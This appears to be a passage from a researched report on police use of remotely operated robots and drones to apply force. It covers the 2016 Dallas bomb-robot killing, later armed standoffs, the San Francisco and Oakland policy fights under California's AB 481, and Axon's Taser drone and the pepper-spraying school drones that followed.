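The police regarded Johnson as a continuing threat. He had fired at them repeatedly through walls that did not stop bullets, and he said he wanted to kill more of them. Brown said at a news conference that the negotiations had broken down into an exchange of gunfire, according to The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016). Pulling the officers back might not have made anyone safer. Johnson had killed Smith from a second-floor window, and with the hallway unguarded he might have reached a window again.

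Critics could answer that he was wounded, alone and cornered, and that the police had held him there for hours. When the charge went off, he was on the floor in front of a robot he had reason to think was bringing him a phone. Gordon was still talking to him, but by then only to buy time for the robot. If the danger was in the hallway, officers could have looked for better cover and sealed off the streets below his windows, where few people would have been at that hour.

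Johnson's talk of bombs complicates both answers. In a 2016 defence of the police, quoted in Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), the paper's then editor, Joe Pappalardo, argued that it meant people were in immediate danger, because any officer who came near that part of the college risked an explosion. But that is mainly a reason to stay away from Johnson. If he had planted bombs around the city, killing him would not have disarmed them, and he was the one person who could say where they were. If he had a bomb with him, a pound of C-4 might have set it off. The argument is strongest if he could have triggered a bomb himself at any moment. Searches of downtown later found no explosives, although Brown said, according to The World's *Using a robot’s bomb to kill* (2016), that Johnson had material for making them. What the police found later would not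 matter under *Graham*, which rules out hindsight.

An American court would very probably have ruled for the police. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Barnes* would have strengthened their case, because it requires judges to consider the whole encounter, including the five murders and hours of intermittent shooting. It would also have let a lawyer for Johnson's family ask why the officers stayed in a hallway without cover. That question would have been central under two stricter standards, California's "necessary" test and the UN principle that intentional killing must be "strictly unavoidable". On the public evidence, it is hard to say whether the police could have met them.

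### An officer out of danger

American police mostly praised the operation. New York's police department did so within days, Gizmodo Australia reported, and Brown told CNN that he would do it again in the same circumstances. His critics included civil-liberties advocates, arms-control groups and legal experts, according to Police1. James found that some law-enforcement officials also worried that other agencies might copy the operation.

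Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, has developed the criticism further than any other legal scholar. In *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks*, she wrote that the Dallas robot was "remote-controlled, not autonomous". Her concern was how distance affects the law. In *Policing Police Robots*, she explains that courts defer heavily to officers because officers make quick decisions in fear for their lives, and that courts often defer even when the fear proves mistaken. An operator who is out of range cannot claim that fear, so the justification for killing a suspect must rest on danger to other people.

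Dallas was only a partial example of this. Banes, Gordon and the rest of the team were about 30 feet from Johnson's rifle, so they were already in real danger, and the robot spared them only the extra danger of an assault. Brown relied on that comparison when he said that other options would have exposed officers to great danger. The comparison shows that using the robot was better for the officers than storming the hallway. It does not show that the police had to end the standoff that night, and they would have needed a reason to attack even if attacking carried no risk to them.

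Distance can also give police more time, and a robot can help them use that time to talk. In 2015 police in San Jose used a bomb robot to deliver a phone and a pizza during a standoff, according to WGBH (2016). A phone in Johnson's hands might have let Gordon negotiate from behind better cover, removing one reason to hurry. Instead the phone was a ruse. In 2023 a Dallas police spokeswoman told the Dallas Observer that robots help officers communicate and negotiate with suspects. That depends on suspects believing what police say about the robot, and the Dallas ruse gave them a reason to doubt it.

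Some experts quoted by James expected the opposite, that distance would make killing easier. One, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that the further officers are from the consequences of force, "the easier it becomes to use that tactic". Another said that police exist to protect the public, including "some people who do some bad things". The last decade offers little support for the fear that the method would spread rapidly. The Dallas Observer found in 2023 that American police had hardly taken it up. It gave the price of the machines as one reason, but this explains little, because the Pentagon gave police 479 bomb robots between 2006 and 2014, James reports, and the one in Dallas survived the blast. A more likely reason is that few standoffs resemble the one in El Centro. The Dallas police said that they would keep the option, and San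 Francisco's supervisors had Dallas in mind when they debated lethal robots in 2022.

### The sniper comparison

The best reply to Joh's argument is that police snipers raise the same question. One expert told reporters that the Dallas bomb did not "seem fundamentally ethically different from another distance weapon, like a sniper rifle". Snipers are seldom in danger themselves, and courts judge their shots by the danger to others. If an operator's safety made a killing unlawful, most sniper shots would be unlawful too. Dallas police had used a sniper in June 2015 to kill the man in the armoured vehicle, who had attacked their headquarters.

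Distance alone does not make the use of a robot wrong, and Joh does not claim that it does. But the cases differ in two practical ways.

A robot with a bomb can reach suspects whom a sniper can't, because a sniper needs a line of sight. A suspect whom a sniper can see can often see out and shoot too. Johnson was behind a corner, so without a robot the police would have had to storm the hallway or keep waiting. The risk of storming and the lack of a clear shot push police to wait. The robot removes that pressure when suspects have shut themselves in, which is when waiting is most likely to work.

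The other is timing, because a police sniper can hold fire until the suspect raises a gun at someone. In WFAA's account, Borchardt pressed the detonator when the robot had come close enough, not in response to anything new that Johnson did. In effect, police had decided to kill Johnson before the robot set off. Borchardt had live video and could have waited for Johnson to aim, though Johnson might have shot the robot or noticed the charge. A rule for such operations could require the operator to confirm, at the moment of firing, that the suspect still threatens somebody.

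Joh's main proposal was national standards for police robots. American police had adopted body cameras first and regulated them later, often inconsistently, and she expected the same with robots. The federal government could encourage national standards by funding robots only for departments that had guidelines on deadly force. James offered Congress similar options, including conditions on the robots that the Pentagon gives away. Joh also favoured a ban on police robots that use weapons without a human decision, at least until there were policies on control, security and accountability.

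### Later standoffs

Police have since used robots in many armed standoffs, usually to look around, talk to people or release gas. In some cases the robot itself applied force to a person. In one of these, in Maine, the robot delivered a bomb, as in Dallas.

In June 2018 Michael Grendell, 61, was firing at police from his house in Dixmont, Maine. After a long standoff, state police used a robot to place an explosive in the house, and much of the building collapsed. State police said Grendell came out of the rubble with a baseball bat, dropped it and picked up a gun despite orders not to (Bangor Daily News, 2018). Three troopers shot him. He survived wounds to the face and torso, according to another Bangor Daily News (2018) report.

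The police said they had meant to drive Grendell out of the house. "We try and avoid that deadly force option," said John Cote, the head of the state police. But an explosion that flattens a house with a man inside is likely to kill or seriously injure him, so it is deadly force whatever the police intended. The robot's charge was therefore force against a person, although troopers fired the bullets. Grendell sued 18 members of the state police and one of the attorney general's staff, and asked the court to bar the police from bombing or shooting anyone again (Bangor Daily News, 2019). His lawyers sought $120 million, but he settled for $400,000, the most Maine law allows in a suit against the government (Bangor Daily News, 2022). As in Dallas, the case ended without a ruling on the explosive.

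In July 2021, a gunman inside a house in Levelland, Texas, killed a sheriff's sergeant and wounded other officers. Police sent in robots and then used gas, which drew him out, NTD reported. It is unclear from NTD's account whether the gas came from the robots.

The Dallas police had a second notable robot case on 4 January 2023. Kevin Knowles, a 31-year-old man who had crashed a car and fired shots on a golf course, hid in a drainage culvert. His bullets hit a search robot and an officer's shield, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported. After six hours, a police robot rolled up to the culvert and released gas, and Knowles ran out. Officers arrested him uninjured, according to Landers and Jones in *Watch Dallas Police Robot Flush Out Suspect in 6-Hour Culvert Standoff*. Unlike the 2016 gunman, Knowles had not killed five people and was not in a building with thin walls, so the comparison proves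 little about 2016. It does show that a police robot can help end an armed standoff with a less-lethal weapon.

In September 2024 Felix Delarosa, wanted for a parole violation, locked himself in a hotel room in Lubbock, Texas, and fired at officers. A police sniper wounded him, and the police then sent in a bomb robot because he was still armed, according to KFI AM 640's *Texas Man Shoots At Police Robot; Robot Dodges Bullet, Teargases Him* (2024). Delarosa threw a sheet over the robot and shot at it. According to Counter-IED Report's *Texas*, the operator shook off the sheet, filled the room with tear gas and drove the robot on top of Delarosa when he crawled out through the window. Officers then took him to an ambulance.

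So the robot applied force twice, once with gas and once with its own weight. Bomb robots can weigh several hundred pounds, and Delarosa already had a gunshot wound, though news outlets treated the episode as comic. Rules that regulate the weapons on a robot would not clearly cover an operator who uses the robot itself as a weapon.

According to CBS News' *Barricaded gunman surrenders after repeatedly firing at SWAT in Irving standoff*, police in Irving, Texas, used drones, gas and robots against a man who had fired a rifle at a SWAT team from several places in a house, and he surrendered. It is not clear that any of the robots applied force.

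In June 2026, deputies in Sacramento County, California, used a drone to disarm Austin Carter, a wanted parolee with a history of violence. Carter had barricaded himself in a dark garage and stopped answering negotiators. A drone's camera showed him motionless, holding a large knife, and deputies feared that he was lying in wait. They taped a strong magnet to a drone, and the pilot flew it to within inches of Carter and lifted the knife out of his hand without striking him, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026). A police dog then made the arrest, leaving him with a minor bite. Carter turned out to be in an altered state of consciousness, not lying in wait, and the deputies learned this only because they could get close without having to shoot.

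## San Francisco and Oakland, 2022: a permission granted and withdrawn

Six years after Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb robot, San Francisco had neither approved nor prohibited the tactic, and a new state law required it to choose. On 29 November 2022 the city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, gave police written permission to kill with robots in extreme cases. A week later, after protests, the supervisors replaced the permission with a ban. Across the bay, Oakland police had argued that autumn for keeping the option of a shotgun on a bomb robot, but dropped the proposal before their policy reached the city council. In both cities the robots were remotely operated, so an officer would have decided whether to use the weapon.

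### The law behind both debates

David Chiu, then a state legislator from San Francisco, wrote Assembly Bill 481 to stop police departments from quietly buying dangerous equipment, according to 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024). All ten sponsors were Democrats. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 25 and the Senate 24 to 11 (LegiScan, *CA AB481*, 2021), and the governor signed it on 30 September 2021.

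The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 481* (2021) regulates "military equipment", including much that never belonged to an army. The list starts with remotely piloted ground and air vehicles and also includes armoured trucks, explosive breaching tools, tear gas and launchers for rubber bullets. For each item, a department must write a policy giving the number it owns, the cost, the training and the authorised uses. An elected body, such as a city council, must then approve the policy by ordinance. Every year the department must publish a report on how it used the equipment and hold a public meeting, and the elected body must decide whether to renew its approval.

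The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 257-22* (2022) lists the findings an elected body must make before it can approve equipment. The main one is that the equipment is necessary because no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety for officers and civilians. Another is that the policy will safeguard the public's welfare, safety and civil rights.

Before 2022 a department with no rule on robots could use one to kill, as Dallas did, and justify it afterwards under the general law on force. Under AB 481 a department needs approval before it uses equipment for a new purpose or in a new manner, so in principle it may not use a robot in a way its policy leaves out. In practice a department can list uses so broad, such as "critical incidents", that almost anything fits. Jennifer Tu, who tracked the new policies across the state for the American Friends Service Committee,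 a Quaker organisation, told Mission Local (2022), a San Francisco news site, that as she understood it most departments had not mentioned robots. She suspected that most policies had left room for robots to use force.

The necessity test also has a gap, because it applies to the equipment and not to each use. A bomb robot passes easily, since the alternative is a technician walking up to the bomb. Once it passes, the same finding can cover any other use the policy lists, including killing someone.

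The legislature has since amended the law's definitions, effective January 2025, but California's *Government Code* still requires approval by ordinance. In its *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 "Military Equipment" Use Policies* (2024), the California Department of Justice reminded all of the state's police agencies of their duties.

### Oakland: a shotgun on a bomb robot

The Intercept's *Oakland Cops Hope to Arm Robots With Lethal Shotguns* (2022) describes a meeting on 21 September 2022 at which a subcommittee of Oakland's Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, discussed the police department's robots. One accessory was a PAN ("percussion actuated nonelectric") disruptor, a steel barrel that uses a blank shotgun shell to blast water into a suspected bomb. Lieutenant Omar Daza-Quiroz, speaking for the department, said that officers took special care to load only blanks.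 Tu, who sat on the subcommittee, asked what would happen if somebody loaded a live round. Daza-Quiroz said that it would fit, and "you'd be getting a shotgun round".

A commissioner asked whether the department planned to use live rounds. Daza-Quiroz said no, then described a gunman barricaded in a house that officers could not reach. When Tu proposed a rule against live rounds, Daza-Quiroz answered, "I don't want to add a prohibited use." His colleague Joseph Turner pointed out that the Dallas officers had surely not expected to deliver a bomb by robot either.

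Turner was right that nobody can list every emergency in advance, but the same argument would justify keeping every weapon available. AB 481 exists so that elected officials can consider such uses before an emergency. The department also had not tested the accuracy of the disruptor it was asking to keep as a lethal option. It had never fired a live round from the disruptor, for fear of breaking the $3,000 attachment.

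The police favoured wording that would have allowed lethal robots in "certain catastrophic, high-risk, high-threat, mass casualty events". Tu objected that these terms were undefined. When The Intercept asked for a definition, Daza-Quiroz replied that such incidents "can vary in scope and nature". Even with better definitions, the phrase would still have described an event, while the law on deadly force is about what a particular person is about to do. A mass shooting, for example, is still a mass-casualty event when the gunman has been cornered for four hours and has stopped firing.

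After several weeks the police and the commission agreed to prohibit any offensive use of robots against people, except to deliver pepper spray. Tu doubted that the police had changed their minds. She thought they had run short of time, because they could have lost the right to use their robots at all if they missed the deadline for submitting a policy. Daza-Quiroz lent this view some support when he told The Intercept that the department was still researching the lethal option.

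The Oakland Police Department's *Departmental General Order I-26*, in an undated version without the chief's signature, turns the compromise into detailed rules. Officers may not load a live round into the disruptor, and a second officer must check that the rounds are blanks. They may not use the disruptor as force on a person even with a blank, which is sensible, since a jet of water that breaks open a bomb can also kill. They may not use the robot's arm as force either, though they may poke someone with it to get their attention or use it to pull someone out of danger. A lieutenant or higher-ranking officer must approve each deployment, except in an emergency, when a lower-ranking commander may approve it and seek confirmation afterwards.

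A footnote limits the order to robots that people control directly and excludes "autonomous or partially autonomous robots". The two cities' only detailed rules on robotic force therefore do not apply to machines that choose their own targets. AB 481 would probably cover an armed autonomous robot, because its list includes weaponised vehicles of any kind. It is less clear whether the law covers an unarmed robot that nobody pilots, because the first item on the list includes only vehicles that are "remotely piloted".

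### San Francisco's text, draft by draft

San Francisco's police submitted their policy in May 2022, and it had gone through 11 public hearings by December, according to the San Francisco Police Commission's *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2023). It covered 17 ground robots, five of them broken, ranging from heavy bomb-disposal machines to ones small enough to throw. Oakland, not San Francisco, owned the model used in Dallas, although Mission Local reported that San Francisco's Remotec F5A was the same model.

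As first submitted, the policy did not mention force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the board's Rules Committee, added a line: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." A week later the police replaced it with a sentence that allowed deadly force. Peskin told Mission Local that he accepted this because the department had convinced him that "there could be scenarios where deployment of lethal force was the only option". His committee unanimously approved a version of it on 14 November, and the full board amended it twice more.

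| Version | Deadly force by a ground robot | What officers must do or decide first | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First police draft | Not mentioned | Nothing specific to robots | Nobody named |
| Peskin's sentence | Banned, along with all other force against people | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Police replacement, accepted in committee | Allowed if there is an imminent risk of death to the public or officers | Judge that the risk outweighs "any other force option" | Nobody named |
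| Board amendment of 29 November | Allowed on the same condition | Try other force or de-escalation and fail, or evaluate both and conclude that they would fail | The chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations |
| Board amendment of 6 December | Banned | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Peskin's sentence gave officers no discretion. It also covered less-lethal weapons, so police could not have used a robot to pepper-spray a suspect, which Oakland allows. Officers could still have sent a robot to look into a room or deliver a phone.

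The police sentence is hard to apply because it compares a risk with a "force option", and one can't outweigh the other. Presumably the drafters meant that no other kind of force would deal with the danger. Even on that reading, officers did not have to try anything else or consider methods without force, such as waiting or talking. California's "necessary" test for deadly force was already stricter and would have applied to a robot anyway, so the sentence added almost nothing to the law that officers had to follow.

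Peskin's amendments of 29 November were stricter. *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approve Police Robots For Deadly Force Situations* (Symon, 2022) overstated them by reporting that they limited the robots to cases in which every alternative was exhausted. Officers could satisfy the rule by trying "alternative force options or de-escalation tactics", so firing tear gas without any attempt to talk would have been enough. They could also try nothing if they had evaluated the alternatives and concluded that these would not work, a judgment they would have made under pressure.

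The approval requirement was more definite because it named the only three people who could give approval. It would have prevented a sergeant at the scene from making the decision alone, and a court or a family would have known who had made it. The American Friends Service Committee calls the requirement "a perfunctory check" in its article, published as the ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate*, and argues that police habitually offer rules about who may use a weapon when the public is asking whether anyone should.

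The Dallas operation would probably have met San Francisco's amended rule. The police chief approved the use of the robot, and his officers had negotiated for hours and rejected several other ways of attacking. The rule would not have required them to consider tear gas in particular, to give a warning, or to check at the moment of detonation that the suspect still threatened anyone. Whether or not the Dallas police were right, the rule is a weak constraint if it approves what a department would have done anyway.

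### The vote of 29 November

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 29 November record four votes on the robots and show that some supervisors were unsettled. Hillary Ronen, an opponent of lethal robots, moved an amendment to the equipment policy, which failed 5 to 6. The minutes do not give its wording. The requirement to consider alternatives passed 9 to 2, and the list of approving officers passed 11 to 0. The ordinance then passed 8 to 3, with Ronen, Dean Preston and Shamann Walton against it. Three of the eight who voted for it, Connie Chan, Gordon Mar and Myrna Melgar, had supported Ronen's amendment.

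The San Francisco Police Department defended lethal robots as a tool for rare catastrophes. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), its chief, William Scott, called them a last resort and said that "unthinkable mass violence is becoming more commonplace". The department ruled out putting guns on robots. Instead, a robot would carry an explosive charge to a building where an armed person was holding out, either to break into the building or to "incapacitate or disorient" the person.

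A police spokesperson told Mission Local that the department had no "specific plan in place" for lethal force by robot, because such cases would be so unusual. This made it hard for the supervisors to judge whether the option was necessary. AB 481 requires an elected body to find necessity, and Preston complained of "zero showing of necessity" (quoted in NBC Palm Springs, 2022). The board's ordinance makes that finding in one sentence that covers the department's entire list of equipment.

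The department's force policy classed an explosive charge as an "intermediate" option, which became deadly force only if it seriously injured or killed someone. A spokesperson told Axios that charges "could potentially cause injury or be fatal" (*New ordinance lets police robots use lethal force*, 2022). The classification makes little sense as a rule for officers, who have to choose the weapon before they know the result.

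Tifanei Moyer of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights saw the policy as punishment without trial, and told Mission Local that the city was debating whether police could use robots "to execute citizens". The phrase is forceful, but the department's aim was to stop a killer, not to punish one, and her objection would apply equally to any police shooting. The ACLU had argued more specifically, in published advice, that a robot's operator sees less than an officer on the spot and so is more likely to use force wrongly or on the wrong person. Tu thought it was easier to hurt someone "via a video screen" than face to face.

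The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, focused on the list of situations in which police could use a robot at all, which included "criminal apprehensions" and "exigent circumstances", and called it dangerously broad. The list was broad, but the sentence on deadly force set a narrower condition within it. Opposition also came from well beyond the Bay Area. In a 2022 letter, *San Francisco Police Department's Proposed Use of Equipment Policy*, the Rutherford Institute, a civil-liberties organisation in Virginia, warned the board about militarised police.

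### The reversal

A San Francisco ordinance needs two votes, usually a week apart, and the second is normally a formality. After the first vote, Chief Scott said he was "humbled by" the "overwhelming support" of the mayor, the board and the people of the city. National news organisations had also picked up the story. Har and Lauer (2022), in *Police can now legally use killer robots*, called the "unabashedly liberal" city an unlikely proponent of weaponised police robots.

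Mar announced that he had changed his mind, having become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent the policy would set for other cities, Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports. Forty-four community and civil-liberties groups signed a letter against the policy, according to 48 Hills. Preston warned that the first vote had been illegal and asked the board to send the matter back to committee, and Peskin said he would support that.

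On Monday 5 December, the three supervisors who had voted no joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall. One sign read "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots" (Associated Press story in Fortune, 2022). The next day, Preston told his colleagues that the public had not had enough time to comment. The policy had been before the board for about six months, but the sentence permitting deadly force had appeared only in the autumn, and few people outside the committee had heard of it before Mission Local's report.

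The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2022) for 6 December show that the board nearly loosened the policy by mistake. Peskin first moved to strike out the previous week's amendments without adding anything, and the motion passed 6 to 5. Read literally, it would have removed the requirements on alternatives and senior approval but left the police department's original permission in the policy. Ronen and Walton, both firm opponents of lethal robots, voted against it. Ronen then moved to undo the vote, and all 11 members agreed. Peskin's next motion, which passed 8 to 3, struck out the amendments and added that robots "will not be used as a deadly force option".

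Both of the well-known votes were 8 to 3, but different people were in the minority. Chan, Mar, Melgar, Peskin and Ahsha Safai switched from supporting permission to supporting prohibition, while Matt Dorsey, Rafael Mandelman and Catherine Stefani still supported permission.

The vote of 6 December did not complete the law. The board passed the amended text again on first reading, 11 to 0, although it did not have to, and gave final approval on 13 December by 10 to 1, with Dorsey against. The mayor signed it on 22 December, and it took effect a month later. At Peskin's request, the board also sent a duplicate of the ordinance, cut down to the robot policy alone, to his committee without a dissenting vote. The supervisors had banned lethal robots, but the duplicate let them reopen the question without delaying the rules for everything else on the list.

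### The policy in force in 2026

The ban is still in the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, which, as posted in 2026, contains the same sentence that the board adopted in December 2022. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 390-26* (2026), passed 11 to 0 on 30 June 2026, lets police go on using the equipment as described in the department's latest annual report. Dorsey and Mandelman, who had both voted against the ban in 2022, voted for the resolution.

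The ban is narrower than Peskin's original sentence. It prohibits only deadly force, and the robot section does not mention less-lethal force. Officers may still use robots for "criminal apprehensions" and "exigent circumstances", so using a robot to release gas into a room would not break the ban, though it would have to comply with the department's general rules on force.

It is unclear whether the ban covers explosives. In its 2022 statement the department treated a robot with a charge as "a potentially deadly force option" that needed a senior officer's approval, which would put it under the ban. But the department also classed the charge as intermediate force unless it killed or seriously injured someone. An officer who wanted to drive a man out of a building with an explosion, as state police tried to do in Maine in 2018, could therefore claim that deadly force was never intended. The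 policy also lists the PAN disruptor as a tool for breaching doors, and one authorised use is "encounters with barricaded suspects". Unlike Oakland's order, the policy does not forbid using the device on a person or loading it with a live round, though the general ban would still prohibit shooting someone with it.

The ban applies to ground robots, and the board approved a separate policy for police drones in another ordinance. If police injured someone in breach of the ban, that person could not recover damages for the breach itself, because the ordinance excludes that liability. They could still bring a constitutional claim and cite the ban as evidence. The board's strongest means of enforcement is the annual review, when it can refuse to renew approval.

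So far there has been little to enforce. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists seven operational uses of robots during the year, all involving small throwable machines that helped officers find suspects. The department used its larger robots only for training. It reports no injuries or complaints involving the robots and does not plan to buy more, although 48 Hills reported in 2024 that the department wanted a robot dog.

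Police lobbied in other Californian cities too, and a later bill was meant to settle the question for the whole state. The American Friends Service Committee found that elected officials rarely limited police proposals without organised opposition, whether in conservative counties or in Los Angeles. It names Santa Cruz, Richmond and Oakland as places where such opposition led to restrictions.

### Wording, police or machine?

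The wording seems to have mattered least to the people who protested. On 29 November the board tightened it by adding a duty to consider alternatives and a short list of approving officers, and the outcry still grew. Preston voted for both amendments and then against the ordinance, so a better rule would not have satisfied him. But it mattered a great deal that the permission was written down. Departments that never mentioned robots in their policies kept much of the same freedom and attracted little attention, while San Francisco put the power into a sentence that a reporter could quote. Peskin's attempt to ban robotic force led the police to write that sentence. If he had left the first draft alone, there might have been no controversy and no ban.

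The organised opposition's arguments drew on distrust of the police. The American Friends Service Committee pointed out that between 2013 and 2021 San Francisco police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people, and 4.3 times more likely to kill Latino people. In the press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course*, Preston called for less use of force by police in general and cited the number of police killings nationwide.

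But if that distrust alone had driven the reversal, the supervisors would also have had reason to revisit the guns. Critics had complained for weeks that the department had left 375 of its 608 semi-automatic assault rifles out of the policy by defining them as standard-issue weapons, which meant it would not have to report how officers used them. The amendment of 6 December changed nothing about rifles. Rifles are also the more immediate danger, since the annual report that records seven harmless uses of robots in 2025 also records that an officer killed a suspect with an automatic rifle.

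So the robot probably turned a local policy dispute into an international story and changed five votes. Part of that reaction may have rested on a misunderstanding, since the robots in films decide for themselves whom to kill and San Francisco's did not. The police tried to correct this by putting "Remote-Controlled Robots" in the title of their statement. But the more careful critics never claimed that the robots were autonomous. They worried about an officer with a poor view of the scene and little at stake. That objection applies to both the machine and the police, and it would remain even if everyone understood exactly how the robot worked.

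These inferences concern the people who organised, protested and wrote to their supervisors, who are not a random sample of the city. Chief Scott's claim of overwhelming public support rested on a board vote, which is no better a measure of public opinion. Readers who commented on Mission Local's report disagreed with one another. Several wanted no lethal robots, while one asked why officers should risk their lives if a robot could shoot more accurately. Another supported the robots but proposed that the highest-ranking officer on duty, away from the scene, should authorise each use by phone, that dispatchers should log the request, and that the robot should give the suspect a spoken warning first. The board's version required senior approval but did not require a warning.

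## Axon's Taser drone and the school drones that followed

In 2022, Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, proposed stationing drones armed with Tasers in schools to stop mass shootings. The weapon was less deadly than those San Francisco debated putting on robots later that year, but most of Axon's ethics board resigned over the plan, and the company paused the project within days. With money from Florida and Georgia, a startup in Austin, Texas, has since begun equipping schools with drones that can pepper-spray and ram people. Human pilots fly these drones and decide when to use force, but they work for a private company and sit in a control room hundreds of miles from the school.

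### Axon's plan and its conditions

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 students and two teachers at an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, while police waited more than an hour to enter the classroom. Nine days later Axon (2022) announced that it had begun developing a Taser drone that could incapacitate a gunman in less than 60 seconds. First responders would operate it remotely and could hit a target up to 40 feet away, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). The company promised a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024.

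Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, set out three "laws" for such machines. The first requires a person whose identity the system has checked to make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. Smith (2022) added in *How non-lethal armed drones can help address school shootings* that this person should be "a highly trained law enforcement official". The second law allows only non-deadly force and requires operators who are not in immediate danger to de-escalate whenever possible and use the least force necessary. This partly answers Elizabeth Joh's worry about operators who use force while in no danger themselves. The third law requires agencies to publish their policies in advance, record every use of force and let an oversight committee review it.

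These conditions were stricter than the rules San Francisco's police proposed that autumn, but they were only a company's promises, and the need for speed made the first one harder to keep. Axon planned software to help operators aim. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) describes a 2019 book in which Smith imagined a shooting at a daycare centre. Software detects the gunfire, releases a drone and looks for muzzle flashes, and police fire the Taser, all within two seconds of the first shot. In that time, an officer can do little except accept the software's target. The 2022 plan allowed up to a minute, which leaves more time for a real decision, but a drone meant to stop a massacre is more useful the faster it acts.

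### The ethics board walks out

Axon had an AI Ethics Board of 12 outside academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, including the law professor Ryan Calo. The board had spent more than a year on a much narrower idea, a trial in which police would use a Taser drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against the trial.

The former members explained the vote in a report released with the Policing Project (2023), a research centre at New York University. They took seriously the chance that such a drone could save lives, but voted no mainly because they did not trust the users. They argued that police agencies often failed to enforce their own policies and that Axon could not properly vet the drones' operators. They also feared that police would use force more often once it became easier. If Axon went ahead anyway, they wanted it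 never to release a drone with an autonomous weapon and to sell only to agencies that had legislators' approval, much as California's AB 481 requires for police equipment.

Axon disclosed the vote in its June announcement and said it had asked the board to reconsider after the shootings. But the board had never considered schools, and its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the board. One member then told Reuters that nine of the 12 were leaving, and on Sunday 5 June Smith paused the project. Only eight had voted against the earlier trial, so at least one member who had supported it left over the school plan.

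The nine explained their resignations the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They objected to the plan's reliance on constant camera surveillance, which they had warned Axon against for years, and wrote that the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Many of them thought the company was "trading on the tragedy". Smith rejected that charge, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), and argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He also retreated from his timetable, calling the school drone "an idea, not a product" in remarks quoted in Government Fleet, though the announcement had given delivery dates without that caveat.

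### Axon after the pause

In September 2022 Axon replaced the board with a council, led by an Axon executive, that advises on a limited number of products a year. In April 2023 the company said it still saw opportunities for "less-lethal robotic payloads". That July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots, some of which can make a noise as loud as a semi-automatic rifle to distract people. Axon had not delivered a Taser drone to any customer by then, and in September 2023 a spokesman said the work was still at an early stage.

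In its reply to shareholders who wanted it to abandon the Taser drone, Axon estimated that police could have used a less-lethal drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings. It did not share the analysis with The Markup. Even if the figure is right, it counts only the shootings that a drone might replace. The ethics board worried that officers would also use a Taser, because it was easy, in cases where they would otherwise have waited or talked.

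In November 2026 Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in the American drone maker Skydio and became the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026) and Roebuck's *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (2026). The companies are promoting drones that fly to emergency calls ahead of officers, which is a different business from Taser drones. But if Axon ever finishes its Taser attachment, it will also control police sales of one of the main drones that could carry it.

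### How the school drones work

Justin Marston, who runs the Austin startup Campus Guardian Angel, also cites Uvalde as his inspiration. He had seen Russian and Ukrainian forces attack each other with cheap drones and thought non-lethal ones might have saved lives at Uvalde. Many news reports in 2026 call the company Mithril Defense.

Its drones are about the size of a pizza and are stored in armoured boxes in school hallways. A teacher or administrator presses a panic button to alert the company's operations centre in Austin. Staff there open a three-dimensional map of the school, and pilots fly the drones over the internet, aiming to reach the attacker within 15 seconds. The response crew includes five competitive drone racing pilots, as well as former emergency dispatchers and SWAT officers, according to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026).

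Marston told Prieur (2025), in *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters*, that the drones use force in steps. The drone first sounds a siren while the crew orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If that fails, the pilot covers the person in pepper spray. Finally, the pilot rams the drone into the person at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compared to a blow from a baseball bat. Such a blow to the head could fracture a skull, so the term "non-lethal", which the company uses, is as doubtful here as it was in North Dakota's debates.

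Facilities Dive reports that certified pilots fly the drones, while a company commander coordinates with the school and the police and "makes decisions on engagement". The teacher's button launches the drones but does not authorise force. Police can watch the live video and talk to the commander, but the company decides whether to use force. This is the largest difference from Axon's plan, in which Smith wanted a trained police officer to decide.

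The company would also use the drones against people without guns. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife (*Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, 2026).

### Florida, Georgia and the delays

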